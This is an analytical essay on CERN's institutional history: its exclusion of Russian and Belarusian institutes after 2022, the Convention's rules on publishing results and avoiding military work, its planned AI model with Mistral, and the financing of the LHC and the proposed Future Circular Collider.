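Russia invaded Ukraine, an Associate Member State, on 24 February 2022. On 8 March the Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions. Later that month it added restrictions on Belarus and Dubna. According to the CERN Council (2022), CERN stopped issuing contracts of association to new people from Russian and Belarusian institutes, so those already at CERN could stay but their students could not join them. CERN also stopped exchanging money, materials and staff with Dubna, and the two organisations left each other's scientific committees. In June the Council announced that it intended to let the agreements with Russia and Belarus expire.

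The Council still had to confirm this. CERN's co-operation agreements normally renew for another five years unless one side gives notice at least six months before they expire (CERN, 2023). The agreement with Belarus ran until 27 June 2024, so the Council had until late December 2023 to act. It voted by secret ballot on 15 December. The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024) reports that 17 of the 23 members voted to end the agreements and six abstained: Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland. Ending the agreements required two-thirds of all members, or 16 votes, so they would have continued by default if two more governments had abstained.

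By elimination, Poland, the Czech Republic, Bulgaria and Romania all voted to end the agreements. Co-operation with Belarus stopped on 27 June 2024 and co-operation with Russia on 30 November.

The number of people who lost access is uncertain. CERN told the Council that about 1,000 Russian and Belarusian scientists were working with the laboratory when the war began and about 850 in August 2023. By December the number was about 500, a third of whom lived permanently around Geneva. Seryakov says about 800 physicists were excluded. He may be including people in Russia who analysed data and seldom travelled, since he says only a few dozen were at CERN year-round. About 100 found posts that let them continue, mostly by moving to an institute in another country.

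CERN told the Council that 55 of the scientists were "mission critical" for running the LHC. Russia was also going to supply magnets for the LHC upgrade, and CERN had to find other manufacturers. Seryakov suspects the loss delayed the upgrade but offers no evidence.

### Arguments for and against

According to *Large Hadron Collider's operator will end cooperation with Russia in 2024*, the Council's members justified the decision by saying that CERN's core values rested on scientific collaboration as a driver for peace, and that one country's aggression against another was contrary to those values. Some Ukrainian physicists said that continued co-operation would make the invasion look acceptable. Boris Hrynyov, Ukraine's representative at CERN, claimed that the co-operation helped Russia's war effort and that spies were using Dubna to get into the laboratory.

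Many particle physicists disagreed. A group called Science4Peace argued that sanctions on scientists would put no pressure on the Russian government and would hurt colleagues who opposed the war, some of whom had taken risks to say so. Hundreds of Russian physicists working with CERN had signed an open letter against the invasion. The group also asked whether China and other countries would still invest in international projects if their partners might later exclude them. The physicist John Ellis, who worked at CERN for 38 years, said the Council had thrown away the idea of CERN as a force for peace.

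Opponents also pointed to precedent. CERN had taken no action over Afghanistan, or against the American-led coalition that invaded Iraq. Its only earlier sanctions were against Yugoslavia in 1992, when it followed a UN Security Council resolution. There was no such resolution in 2022, because Russia can veto them.

Science4Peace is probably right that the exclusion did nothing to shorten the war, but this is a weak objection to the Council's stated reason, because the members did not claim that it would. The spying charge is hard to assess. CERN's results are public, but a visitor can still learn about electronics or computing that has other uses, and Western governments had worried about this when they restricted exports to Serpukhov. The question about trust is more serious, since CERN will need partners outside Europe for its next large machine.

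The precedents are less relevant to 2022 than they look. In 1968 CERN wanted access to the most powerful accelerator in the world, which was in the Soviet Union. By 2022 the most powerful accelerator was at CERN, and Russia was one contributor among many. Russia had also invaded Ukraine, an associate member of CERN, and several states on the Council had once been under Soviet control. Most member states had by then cut their own scientific ties with Russia. An ambassador told The Geneva Observer that the real discussions took place in governments and ministries. Scientists who represent their governments on the Council can do little once those governments have decided.

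### Names on papers

The physicists also had to decide how to list authors on their papers. An LHC paper names thousands of authors and their institutes, and after the invasion some members of the collaborations refused to publish alongside Russian state institutes. For about a year the large experiments posted results online but held back the journal versions. In 2023 the collaborations agreed to keep the names of authors from Russia and Belarus but to replace their institutes with a general phrase about institutes that have a co-operation agreement with CERN, which allowed the papers to be published.

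The end of the agreements raised the harder question of who could sign later papers. Physicists can spend a decade building a detector whose data others analyse for twenty years. Ellis considers it a basic rule of science that people who contributed to a result have the right to sign it. Seryakov complains that he and his colleagues will lose authorship of papers based on data they helped to collect, and he has suggested taking the matter to a European court. The collaborations have rules for members who leave, but the physicists who wrote them presumably had voluntary departures in mind.

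### Why Dubna kept its agreement

The Council dealt with JINR, in Dubna, separately because it is an intergovernmental organisation with its own members. JINR's critics replied that it is on Russian territory and gets much of its money from Russia. President Putin did not help JINR's case by attending a ceremony at its new accelerator on 13 June 2024, a week before the Council was due to vote.

According to T-invariant, an attempt to end the agreement with Dubna had already failed in March 2024, when Germany abstained. On 20 June, 13 of the 23 members voted to end it, three short of the two-thirds majority of 16 they needed. The two-thirds rule makes it hard for CERN to start co-operating with an outside body, but it also makes it hard to end an agreement that renews automatically.

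About 400 people from Dubna were able to keep working with CERN. Some physicists had hoped that Russians from other institutes could join them by taking a second post at Dubna, but both sides prevented this. CERN accepts no new people from Dubna, and Mikhail Kovalchuk, an ally of Putin's who runs the Kurchatov Institute, forbade his staff to seek posts at Dubna. The laboratories under him include the one at Serpukhov, where CERN's engineers once lived with their families.

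In 2026 Russia has neither an agreement with CERN nor active observer status. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, a page for visiting scientists, confirms that the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna still takes part and that the restrictions of March 2022 still apply. If CERN's agreement with JINR renewed automatically on the usual terms, it will run until January 2030.

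### Partners and members

Soviet and Western physicists worked together closely and produced results sooner than either group could have alone. But each side owned its accelerators and could stop admitting the other when an agreement ran out. In six decades of co-operation, neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever had a vote at CERN, and CERN never had one at the institute in Protvino. This separation made it easy for governments to agree to the work during the Cold War, since they risked little, and fairly easy to end it in 2024.

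Chatham House, a London policy institute, cites Russia's suspension as a sign that CERN's structure offers some protection against the conduct of individual states, but the example is limited evidence of this because Russia was not a Member State. If a Member State invaded a neighbour, the Council could not simply wait for an agreement to expire. It could expel the member only for failing to meet its obligations under the Convention, and a country that started a war might still be meeting all of them if it paid its contribution on time.

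## Open publication and the ban on military work

CERN could end its agreement with Russia, but it could not keep its results from Russian physicists, because the Convention obliges it to make them public. A single sentence in Article II provides that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and that its experimental and theoretical results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". The two rules support each other, because having to publish makes CERN a poor place to develop a weapon, and the ban on military work gives it fewer reasons to keep secrets.

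### What the Convention leaves open

The Convention sets no deadline for publication, so physicists can hold a result back while they check it. It is also unclear whether "results" include the design of a magnet or a piece of software, and in practice CERN decides case by case whether to give them away or license them. The military ban rules out work done for military requirements, but not work that an army might later find useful. The Director-General may accept gifts only if any conditions attached are consistent with CERN's purposes, so a donor could not pay for secret research.

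The governments left themselves freer than CERN to keep information secret. Under Article III, they must make it easy for CERN to exchange people and technical information, but a member can withhold any information if it "considers" that sharing it would harm its security, and each government judges this for itself. Britain already had an atomic bomb in 1953 and France was to test one in 1960, and neither would have signed a treaty that let its partners ask for information from its nuclear laboratories. The exception does not let a member stop CERN from publishing its own findings.

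### How a result becomes public

Most of the physics at CERN comes from the collaborations, so openness depends largely on their rules. In the large LHC experiments, a small group analyzes data and drafts a paper. Reviewers from other parts of the collaboration question it, often for months, and then all the members can comment. Physicists usually settle on their method before they look at the part of the data where a new particle would show up, so that they can't adjust the method to make one appear. Members must keep the result confidential until the collaboration approves it.

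This review does not catch every error. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent from CERN to a laboratory in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Some members declined to sign the paper. The collaboration asked other physicists to look for a mistake, and within six months it had found a badly connected optical fibre, while a neighbouring experiment had measured a normal speed. Publication embarrassed the collaboration, but it also prompted the other experiment to check the result.

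Most papers in particle physics are free to read because of SCOAP3, a consortium of libraries, funding agencies and research institutes that has operated since 2014 with CERN as its host. Libraries pool the money they used to spend on journal subscriptions, and each country contributes roughly according to its share of the papers. The consortium uses this money to pay the publishers, so authors pay nothing.

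The experiments are slower to release data. Under a policy that the four large LHC collaborations adopted in 2020, they begin about five years after collecting the data and aim to release the full set by the time an experiment closes. The delay gives the physicists who built the detector the first chance to make discoveries with it. Before release, the collaborations calibrate the detector signals and reconstruct the particles that caused them, because few people outside could make sense of the raw signals. A Russian physicist who lost access in 2024 can therefore still study older LHC collisions from home, but not the newest ones.

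### Why CERN gave the Web away

The best-known thing CERN has given away is the software for the World Wide Web. In 1989 Tim Berners-Lee, a British computer scientist at CERN, proposed what became the Web to help physicists find information held on incompatible computers. On 30 April 1993 two CERN directors signed a declaration that gave up CERN's rights in the basic software: a simple browser, a server and a library of shared code. Anyone could use, copy, change and redistribute it.

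CERN's stated aim in the declaration was to promote common standards and compatibility in computer networking. More immediately, Berners-Lee wanted CERN to make clear that it would never charge users of the web. Earlier that year the University of Minnesota had announced that it would charge some users of Gopher, a rival system that was then more popular, and developers had begun to avoid it.

CERN probably did not forgo a fortune by giving the Web away. The Web was valuable only if many people used it, and in 1993 they could still have chosen something else. CERN also had no mandate to run a software business, and it needed its money and staff for the LHC. CERN kept the copyright on a later version of the software and released it under an open licence, which was a surer way to keep it available to everyone. By 1995 CERN had left the Web's further development to institutes in the United States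 and France.

### Patents and open hardware

CERN patents some inventions and licenses others to companies rather than giving everything away, usually because a firm won't pay to develop a product that any competitor could copy. The Medipix chips, for example, were developed from particle physics detectors and can count single X-ray photons. Companies pay for licences to use them in medical scanners and other instruments. The income is negligible compared with the members' contributions, and CERN uses much of it to develop further applications.

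CERN wrote its own open hardware licence for electronics in 2011. Anyone may build and sell a design released under it, and the stricter versions require anyone who distributes an improved design to share the improvements. CERN's engineers developed one such design, White Rabbit, to synchronise equipment across many kilometres to within a billionth of a second. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, now uses it to time trades. CERN's Open Source Programme Office signed an agreement in October 2025 to share expertise with a German government centre that promotes open software.

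Open licences do create a difficulty with the military ban. By the usual definition, an open-source licence cannot exclude any field of use, so CERN can't release a design under one and forbid arms manufacturers to use it. The more completely CERN follows Article II's requirement to make its results public, the less control it has over whether its work is used for the military purposes named in the same sentence.

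### Military uses of CERN's physics

Much of CERN's technology has some military use. Software that simulates particles passing through a detector can also predict radiation damage to satellites, including military ones. People also take knowledge with them when they leave. The Iraqi physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar worked at CERN in the 1970s, where he could learn about magnets without doing any military work, and later led his country's secret programme to enrich uranium with large electromagnets.

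The ban also leaves visitors free to do military work elsewhere. Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate and frequent guest at the laboratory, belonged to a group of academics that advised the US Defense Department during the Vietnam War. Radical scientists who protested at CERN in the 1970s objected to the connections between pure physics and the armed forces. The ban does not bind CERN's partners either. The institute at Dubna, whose agreement with CERN the Council kept in 2024, has advertised its work with a Russian company on a fuel-cell drone.

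A more serious charge is that some of CERN's own research bears on weapons. André Gsponer, a physicist who began work at CERN in 1971, made this charge with three co-authors in *La Quadrature du CERN* (1984). The book raised the prospect of weapons that use antimatter, which releases a great deal of energy when it meets ordinary matter. CERN makes antiprotons, the antimatter counterparts of protons, and in the 1980s physicists there learned to slow and trap them. The US Air Force funded studies of antiproton technology in the same decade. *Où va la spirale des hautes énergies du CERN* (Moins!, 2025) still cites the 1984 book in an attack on the laboratory's plans for a larger machine.

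Gsponer's first boss at CERN, the Nobel laureate Georges Charpak, did not take this seriously. According to Gsponer and Hurni, in *Antimatter weapons (1946-1986)*, he called the critics "illuminati" in a 1997 book. CERN answers better by pointing out that all the antimatter it has ever produced would power a light bulb for a few minutes, and that making a gram would take billions of years. It has given this answer mostly to readers of *Angels & Demons*, a thriller in which thieves steal antimatter from the laboratory to make a bomb.

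Article II is a good answer to the fear that CERN could supply a weapon. It does not fully answer the critics' other point, that research can help weapons designers whatever the researchers intend. That is true of most physics, and a ban on everything with a conceivable military use would have ruled out CERN from the start. Article II can only ensure that nobody directs CERN's work towards a weapon and that no army gets the results before everyone else.

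The ban is at least hard to remove, because every Member State would have to accept an amendment to the Convention. Many universities and national laboratories have similar rules, called civil clauses, but their own governing bodies can change them. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), a collection from the group Science4Peace, has chapters on civil clauses in Germany and Japan and on the risk that DESY, an accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, could move from open science to military secrecy.

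### The agreement with Mistral

On 15 October 2026 CERN announced that it had signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a French AI company, to develop large AI models for science. They want to begin with a single "Large Physics Model" for the LHC. Physicists currently reconstruct particles from detector signals with a long chain of specialised algorithms. The new model would learn the whole chain from billions of simulated proton collisions. Physicists could also use it to flag unexpected signals and compare designs for future detectors.

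*CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics* (Duncombe, 2026) describes the model, which is called FLARE. In the first phase it would handle only jets, the narrow sprays of particles that come out of many collisions. Several existing physics models already handle jets. In the second phase it would take in everything the detector recorded from a collision. Maurizio Pierini, who leads CERN's work on AI, expects FLARE to be about as complex as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to train on between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens, the small units into which developers divide the data. He calls the project "high-risk, high-gain" and accepts that the second phase may fail.

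CERN and Mistral disclosed no budget or timeline, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026). They also announced no terms for ownership, licensing or publication. CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, spoke of AI capabilities that can "serve the whole physics community and be shared", but that could mean anything from a free download to access on Mistral's terms.

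If Mistral followed its usual practice, FLARE would be only partly open. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, criticised the company for releasing the weights of its latest models (the numbers a model learns in training) while keeping the training data private. Physicists could run FLARE but could not fully examine how it had learned. CERN could solve this by publishing the simulated collisions itself.

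The Convention probably does not settle the matter. FLARE would be a tool for getting results, and CERN has always used some equipment and software owned by companies. But a closed model would be awkward because, if it replaced the current algorithms, outsiders could not fully repeat an analysis without it, and they could not inspect one of the steps used to produce the data that the experiments release after five years.

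CERN has worked with technology companies before. Since 2001 it has tested computing equipment with firms such as Intel and Oracle through a partnership called CERN openlab, but it less often gives one company a part in building something so close to the physics. Its reasons for working with companies have also changed. CERN released the Web to the whole world, and American companies made most of the money from it. In its AI strategy for 2026 to 2030, CERN still favours open science and open-source software "while protecting critical assets and data", along with partnerships that give its Member States a better return on their investment and strengthen their technological sovereignty. Pierini told Duncombe that Mistral is the only European company at this level.

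Mistral also has military business. Its partnership with Airbus covers Airbus's defence activities, according to Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026*. The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF* reports an alliance with Helsing, a German company that makes AI for weapons. When Mistral (2026) introduced its physics AI for engineers in May, it listed "defense readiness" first among the needs that depend on better engineering. The Mistral executive CERN quoted in October is the vice-president in charge of AI for engineering.

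CERN's general principles for AI restrict its use to non-military purposes, but they cover CERN's own activities, not Mistral's work for other customers. Some particle physicists want laboratories to refuse any partnership linked to military objectives, and by that standard Mistral is at best a doubtful partner. Article II is narrower because it excludes only work for military requirements, and a model of proton collisions is not such work, even if the company that helps build it also works for the arms industry.

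Whether CERN publishes the model and the methods behind it matters more than who Mistral's customers are. If CERN publishes both, anything Mistral's defence customers learn from CERN will be available to everyone else too. If Mistral keeps the methods to itself, a company with military clients will have gained something from a public laboratory that the public does not have.

### Was openness cheap?

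Openness has helped CERN. Members do not have to argue about who owns a discovery, and Estonia has access to the same results as Germany. Institutes in countries that never joined are willing to build parts of detectors because they know they can publish what they find. The military ban presumably made it easier for neutral Switzerland and communist Yugoslavia to sign the Convention alongside NATO members.

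But openness also weakens one reason for paying. A government that only wants to know the mass of the Higgs boson can read it in a journal without contributing to CERN. Countries join anyway, so they must want other things, such as a vote, contracts for their firms, jobs, and a secure place for their physicists. This suggests that governments never thought they were paying for the results themselves, which makes it easy for them to share the results freely.

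Governments have been much more careful with things of commercial or military value, such as reactors, industrial contracts and the laser that the United States kept from Serpukhov. By contrast, no member is known to have wanted a CERN physics result kept secret, so nobody can say whether the publication rule would survive if one did. Governments probably accepted openness because they had little to lose by publishing particle physics, and openness then probably helped CERN by removing a whole class of disputes. The one apparent exception is the Web, which turned out to be enormously valuable, but CERN gave it away before most governments had noticed it, so they never had to decide whether to keep it.

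## Paying for larger machines: the LHC, the cancelled American collider and the Future Circular Collider

Sharing results has cost CERN's members little, but each new machine that produces them has been more expensive than the last. In the early 1990s several governments doubted they could afford the LHC. The United States cancelled a larger collider of the same kind in October 1993, fourteen months before CERN's Council approved the LHC. CERN now wants to build a ring more than three times as long as the LHC, and its members have yet to agree who would pay for it.

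### A tunnel with room for a second machine

CERN could afford the LHC mainly because it already had a tunnel. When the members planned LEP, the electron collider that opened in 1989, Britain and other northern countries wanted the narrowest possible tunnel so that the cost would not endanger the project. Others wanted room for a proton collider later. They compromised on a tunnel wide enough for one proton ring, which looked odd because a proton collider needs two. LEP's magnets could steer electrons and positrons in opposite directions because the particles have opposite charges, but proton beams travelling in opposite directions need opposite magnetic fields. In 1985 Giorgio Brianti of CERN designed a magnet that held both beam pipes and both fields in a single unit, and the LHC uses this design.

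The LHC could also use CERN's existing chain of accelerators and some of LEP's cooling plant and cabling, according to Physics Today's *CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now and Pay for It Later* (1997). The superconducting magnets made up nearly half of the planned cost of 2.6 billion Swiss francs.

The American rival was the Superconducting Super Collider, under construction in Texas. It would have collided protons at 40 TeV, almost three times the LHC's planned 14 TeV, in a new tunnel more than 80 kilometres long. Some Europeans thought CERN should drop the LHC and join the Americans. Herwig Schopper had discussed this in Washington while he was CERN's Director-General. Officials there told him Europe should contribute $100 million to $200 million, but they had already settled the project and offered Europe no real part in shaping it. He could not accept those terms.

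Carlo Rubbia, who succeeded Schopper, argued that more collisions could partly make up for the LHC's lower energy. Protons are made of smaller particles, and a violent collision usually involves only one from each proton. Most of these particles carry a small part of their proton's energy, but a few carry much more, so a collider that produces more collisions also produces more of the rare energetic ones. Rubbia's group calculated that with about a hundred times the usual collision rate, the LHC could find new particles of up to 2.5 or 3 TeV, compared with about 5 TeV for the Super Collider. The weakness of the argument was that the Americans could have raised their own collision rate later, while the LHC's tunnel limited its energy. Still, it persuaded most European physicists to keep supporting the LHC, which was the cheaper machine.

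### The approval of 1994

The Super Collider's cancellation removed the LHC's competitor but helped the sceptics in European governments, who could now ask why Europe should pay for something the Americans had given up. Rubbia left office without getting the LHC approved. His successor, Christopher Llewellyn Smith, had argued against British cuts to CERN in 1985.

In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members voted for the LHC, although five of them still needed confirmation from their governments (CERN, 1994). Although a new programme needed only 13 votes, the Council kept its session open for Germany and Britain, which said they were not ready to vote. At the same session, Spain agreed to settle its unpaid contributions for 1992 and 1993. CERN would borrow the 148 million francs from banks, and Spain would repay it with interest between 1996 and 1999. In return, the Council reduced Spain's contributions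 by an average of 23 per cent over five years.

Germany and Britain wanted the host countries, France and Switzerland, to pay more for the LHC. A British minister told Parliament that the two benefited considerably from having CERN on their territory, and that hosts of such facilities normally paid an extra 10 per cent of a project's cost (Hansard, 1994). For the LHC this came to 290 million francs, and the hosts had offered much less. The two sides settled on about 200 million, according to *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge* (Foà, 1995).

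The Council approved the LHC by consensus on 16 December 1994, on terms that CERN (1994) set out the same day. CERN would build the machine in two stages. The first would have only two-thirds of the main magnets and reach 10 TeV in 2004, and CERN would add the rest by 2008. If countries outside CERN contributed enough, the Council could decide to build the full 14 TeV machine in a single stage. John Adams had won support for the Super Proton Synchrotron in 1970 with a similar plan to leave out half the magnets. But many physicists doubted that the reduced LHC was practical, because its cooling system would have been so complicated. CERN therefore badly needed the outside money.

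The members also froze their contributions for three years. From 1998 the contributions would rise by 1 per cent a year, while CERN planned for inflation of 2 per cent. On those assumptions, members would be paying about 15 per cent less in real terms in 2008 than in 1994. CERN therefore had to build its most expensive machine while its real income fell, and Foà expected the staff to shrink from 3,000 to 2,300 within ten years.

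The large payers also got the 70 per cent test in the Finance Committee in return for agreeing to the LHC. Germany and Britain could together use it to block a budget there.

### Outside money and a smaller budget

Countries outside CERN had traditionally helped pay for detectors but not accelerators. After the Super Collider was cancelled, many American physicists wanted to work on the LHC instead. Llewellyn Smith told the Council that CERN would welcome them, but that taking part should be linked to a financial contribution.

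The United States promised $530 million in equipment rather than cash, about $200 million of it for the accelerator and the rest for the ATLAS and CMS detectors. An American advisory committee had noticed that the country's long-term plan for particle physics still included money for the Super Collider, and recommended spending it on the LHC. CERN (1996) lists smaller promises from Japan (8.85 billion yen in two parts), Russia, Canada and India. In December 1996 the Council dropped the two-stage plan and decided to build the full machine by 2005.

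The outside contributions arrived just as the members were cutting their own. In August 1996 Germany asked to pay less because of the cost of reunification, for which it already had a discount. The other members refused to make a further cut for Germany alone and said that any cut must apply to everyone. As with the British cut proposed in 1985, a general reduction would cost CERN far more than it saved the member that had asked for it. A cut of 8.5 per cent would cost CERN about 80 million francs a year and save Germany roughly 18 million.

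Germany threatened to withdraw and rejoin on different terms, and Britain and a few others also wanted steep cuts. Llewellyn Smith told Physics Today that outvoting Germany and Britain would not have led to "a stable solution", because they paid more than a third of the budget. Compared with the 1994 plan, contributions fell by 7.5 per cent in 1997, 8.5 per cent in the next three years and 9.3 per cent after that. Germany got nearly all it had asked for, unlike in 1970, when it had made threats over the site of an accelerator.

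The Council kept the LHC's own funding unchanged and let CERN spread the payments until 2008, borrowing if necessary. CERN closed two successful experimental programmes and cut salaries by 2.5 per cent in exchange for extra leave. The Americans complained that they had offered money to improve the machine, not to save the member states money. A Dutch delegate, Bernard de Wit, said that the plan worked on paper but had "no contingency".

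### The overrun of 2001

In September 2001 CERN's managers told the members that the LHC would cost 850 million francs more than planned. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) lists the main items in the increase.

| Item | Extra cost in million francs |
|---|---|
| Assembly of the magnets | 180 |
| Unplanned magnet prototypes | 150 |
| Outside contractors | 150 |
| Computing | 120 |
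| Digging the cavern for CMS | 70 |
| CERN's share of the detectors | 50 |
| Shortfall in money from non-members | 50 |
| Smaller items | about 80 |
| Total | 850 |

Luciano Maiani, by then Director-General, said only 480 million of this was for things in the original LHC budget, an overrun of about 18 per cent. CERN had meant to pay for the rest out of its general budget. The members were still furious. The Dutch delegate told Maiani to resign. Hermann Schunck, a German official and the Council's vice-president, said CERN's managers had not taken the tight budget seriously and had started new programmes.

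CERN's research director, Roger Cashmore, blamed the cut of 1996, which he put at 900 million francs in all, slightly more than the overrun. The cut explains why CERN had no reserve to pay for the magnets, but not why they cost more than expected. But the managers had accepted the cut and then failed to reorganise the laboratory around it. CERN Courier's *Committee affirms LHC as global priority* (2002) reports that an outside committee under Robert Aymar, the head of an international fusion project, found the LHC technically sound but found "serious weaknesses" in CERN's control of costs. CERN had not been counting its own staff's salaries in the cost of its projects.

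Maiani asked the members for 4 per cent more, but they received the request poorly. CERN therefore covered the overrun mostly from within, as Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002) explains. It moved the LHC's start back two years to 2007 and stretched the payments to 2010. Late deliveries had made a delay necessary anyway. CERN also decided to close its two older proton accelerators for at least a year from 2005, moved some of their engineers to the LHC, and gave up most research on future accelerators. The members' main concession was to keep their contributions at the agreed level for two years longer than planned.

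CERN also borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending institution, in December 2002. Manufacturers expected payment soon after delivery, so CERN's bills would exceed its income for a few years. Commercial banks had offered only expensive loans. CERN (2002) pointed out that the Council had foreseen a loan when it approved the project in 1996. CERN had to repay the money from later budgets, but a government that would not pay more in 2003 could agree to this because it would only have to keep paying its usual amount for longer.

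Much of the burden of paying for the LHC fell on physicists working on other projects. The CERN theorist Alvaro De Rújula thought that cutting both research and development might be "suicidal". According to Canelli's *Europe’s Future Circular Collider could revolutionize particle physics—if it’s ever built* (2026), CERN shed about 800 permanent staff during construction. The LHC first circulated beams in September 2008, but a faulty connection soon damaged about fifty magnets and delayed the start of physics research until 2010. CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

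### Why Congress cancelled the Super Collider

When Congress stopped the Super Collider, the project had spent over $2 billion, including money from Texas. About a fifth of the work was finished and 2,000 people were still working on it, according to the Texas television station KIII.

The critics' main argument against the American collider was its rising price. The American Institute of Physics's *Looking Back* (1993), written the week after the cancellation, says supporters first put the cost at a little over $4 billion. By 1989 the Washington Post was reporting technical problems that could add 30 per cent. Time's *The 2 Billion Hole* gives a final estimate of up to $11 billion. Scientists in other fields also opposed the project, much as British chemists and biologists had resented paying for CERN.

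The historian Michael Riordan puts more weight on the end of the Cold War. In *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (2000), he argues that it changed how urgent the budget deficit seemed and what American science policy was for. This would help explain why Congress cancelled a collider it had been willing to pay for a few years earlier, when the Soviet Union still existed.

Critics also attacked the management. Government reports highlighted $21,000 spent on buying and watering office plants, which the laboratory's director, Roy Schwitters, called a cheap shot. He was probably right, since the plants had nothing to do with a cost increase of several billion dollars. But the charge was easy to understand, and by then the physicists had few supporters in Congress. Historians have also described a poor fit between the project's university physicists and its engineers from military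 contractors.

### How much of the difference was CERN's structure?

CERN's Council votes on a budget every year, just as the Super Collider depended on an annual vote, so CERN's treaty does not by itself explain why the LHC survived. Llewellyn Smith called the 1994 decision a 20-year commitment, but the members reduced the money two years later.

The treaty made the LHC hard to cancel. A majority in the US Congress could end the Super Collider in an ordinary spending bill and keep the savings. A European government could not stop the LHC by itself. It could only leave CERN or persuade the other members to spend less. Germany and Britain chose to bargain, and CERN ended up with less money but still built the LHC.

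CERN's older machines helped at least as much, because CERN could take money and engineers from them. The people who lost their experiments complained, but most of them also depended on CERN's survival. The Super Collider's planners had set up a new laboratory on an empty site, although Fermilab near Chicago already had the country's most powerful accelerator. When costs rose, the new laboratory had nothing else to cut and had to ask Congress for more money.

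Foreign partners mattered more politically than financially. The American contribution to the LHC accelerator covered perhaps a tenth of its cost. But by 1996 CERN had signed agreements with several governments, and a British delegate said that settling the members' quarrel was crucial to persuading the others to join. The Super Collider had no group of foreign governments that had helped to plan it and would have objected to its cancellation.

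The two projects also differed greatly in price. Ge and Lu (2026), in *How much is too much?*, compared the approved budgets of large accelerators with the size of the economies that paid for them. The LHC's budget was 0.027 per cent of the annual GDP of CERN's members, and the Super Collider's was 0.091 per cent of America's. The LHC's cost then rose by about a third, even on the widest definition, while the Super Collider's more than doubled. Canelli sees the two as the same kind of bet, separated by "the willingness to see the project through". That willingness was surely easier to sustain at a third of the relative price. CERN's members kept paying for the LHC through a crisis, but we don't know whether they would have done the same for a project as expensive, relative to their economies, as the Super Collider.

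### The Future Circular Collider

The Future Circular Collider (FCC) is much closer to the Super Collider in cost. Ge and Lu put its first stage at about 0.09 per cent of GDP. They seem to have used the EU's income, which is smaller than that of CERN's members, so the true figure is probably nearer 0.07 per cent. They also work in China and conclude that a Chinese rival would be much easier to afford. Even so, the FCC would cost CERN's members well over twice as much, relative to their economies, as the LHC did at approval.

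CERN wants to dig a circular tunnel 91 kilometres long and about 200 metres deep on average, under the Geneva region. Banks (2026), in *CERN accepts $1bn in private cash towards Future Circular Collider*, reports that construction would start in 2030 and that the first machine would collide electrons with positrons for about 15 years from 2047. It would produce a million Higgs bosons in all, so physicists could measure the particle's properties about ten times as accurately as with the LHC. A proton collider would replace it in the same tunnel in 2073 and reach about 85 TeV. CERN followed the same sequence with LEP and the LHC.

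The first stage would cost about 15 billion francs. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) gives a figure of €16 billion, which is roughly the same sum. The second stage has no firm price, but the accelerator physicist Vladimir Shiltsev and colleagues estimated that both stages together would cost at least $30 billion, according to a Nature feature of March 2025.

On 22 May 2026, in Budapest, the Council unanimously adopted an updated European strategy for particle physics that makes the FCC CERN's preferred next machine. The vote did not approve construction. According to *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*, published by Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics, the Council asked CERN's management to look for political support and money so that the Council can decide by 2028.

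### Finding 15 billion francs

The members would pay the largest part, with estimates of their share ranging from about half (Feresin, 2026, *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*) to at least two-thirds (Banks). Their contribution would be somewhere between 7.5 billion and 10 billion francs over roughly 17 years of construction.

Supporters of the FCC have suggested raising the members' contributions by about 12 per cent. At 2026 contribution levels, this would bring in almost 150 million francs a year, or 2.5 billion by 2047. CERN would then need another 5 billion to 7.5 billion from its ordinary budget. That is about 300 million to 440 million a year, or a quarter to more than a third of what the members pay now. CERN will have some money to spare when it finishes upgrading the LHC in 2030. But the LHC is supposed to keep running for another decade or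 so after that, and CERN could not cut back the rest of the laboratory as it did after 2001 without closing the machine most of its users work on.

Even the 12 per cent is in doubt, because Germany said publicly in 2024 that it would not raise its contribution. One of its officials had already explained this position to physicists in private during the previous strategy review. Siegfried Bethke, a German physicist and former Council member, told Nature that an increase on this scale was "out of the question". Germany took part in the unanimous vote of May 2026, so it evidently accepts the FCC as the right machine in principle, but it can still refuse to pay more because the strategy commits no government to any sum. Germany could also legally stay out of the FCC, as Denmark stayed out of the Super Proton Synchrotron in 1971, and leave the other members to find its fifth of the money.

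### Private donors and the European Union

In December 2025 CERN announced pledges of €860 million towards the FCC, the first time private donors had offered to help build one of its main machines. The pledges came from the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, the businessmen John Elkann and Xavier Niel, and a fund set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The sum is about 5 per cent of the cost of the first stage, and heise online's *Gigantic LHC successor* calls it far from enough. CERN will presumably receive little of the money unless the Council approves the machine.

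The donors appear to get nothing formal in return. Briefly's *What a $1-billion pledge means for CERN's ambitious supercollider plans* summarises an interview in which CERN described the pledges as having no strings attached. CERN checks the donors first, and the Council looks at the agreements. Under the Convention, donors could not have a vote or set conditions at odds with CERN's purposes. But they have offered money for one particular machine before the governments have decided to build it. This gives them some influence, even if nobody asked for it, because a delegate who prefers a cheaper collider now has to explain why CERN should turn down a billion dollars.

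The European Union could give more. The European Commission included the FCC among 11 "Moonshot" projects in its draft budget for 2028 to 2034, and Feresin reports that CERN hopes for about €3 billion. That is about 280 times what the EU gave CERN in 2025. The EU is only an observer on the CERN Council, but this money would make it one of the FCC's main funders, and it would be surprising if it did not ask for more say. Much of the money would come from taxpayers who already fund CERN through their national governments. Germany is the largest contributor to the EU's budget, so it would pay for part of the FCC through the EU even if it paid no more to CERN directly.

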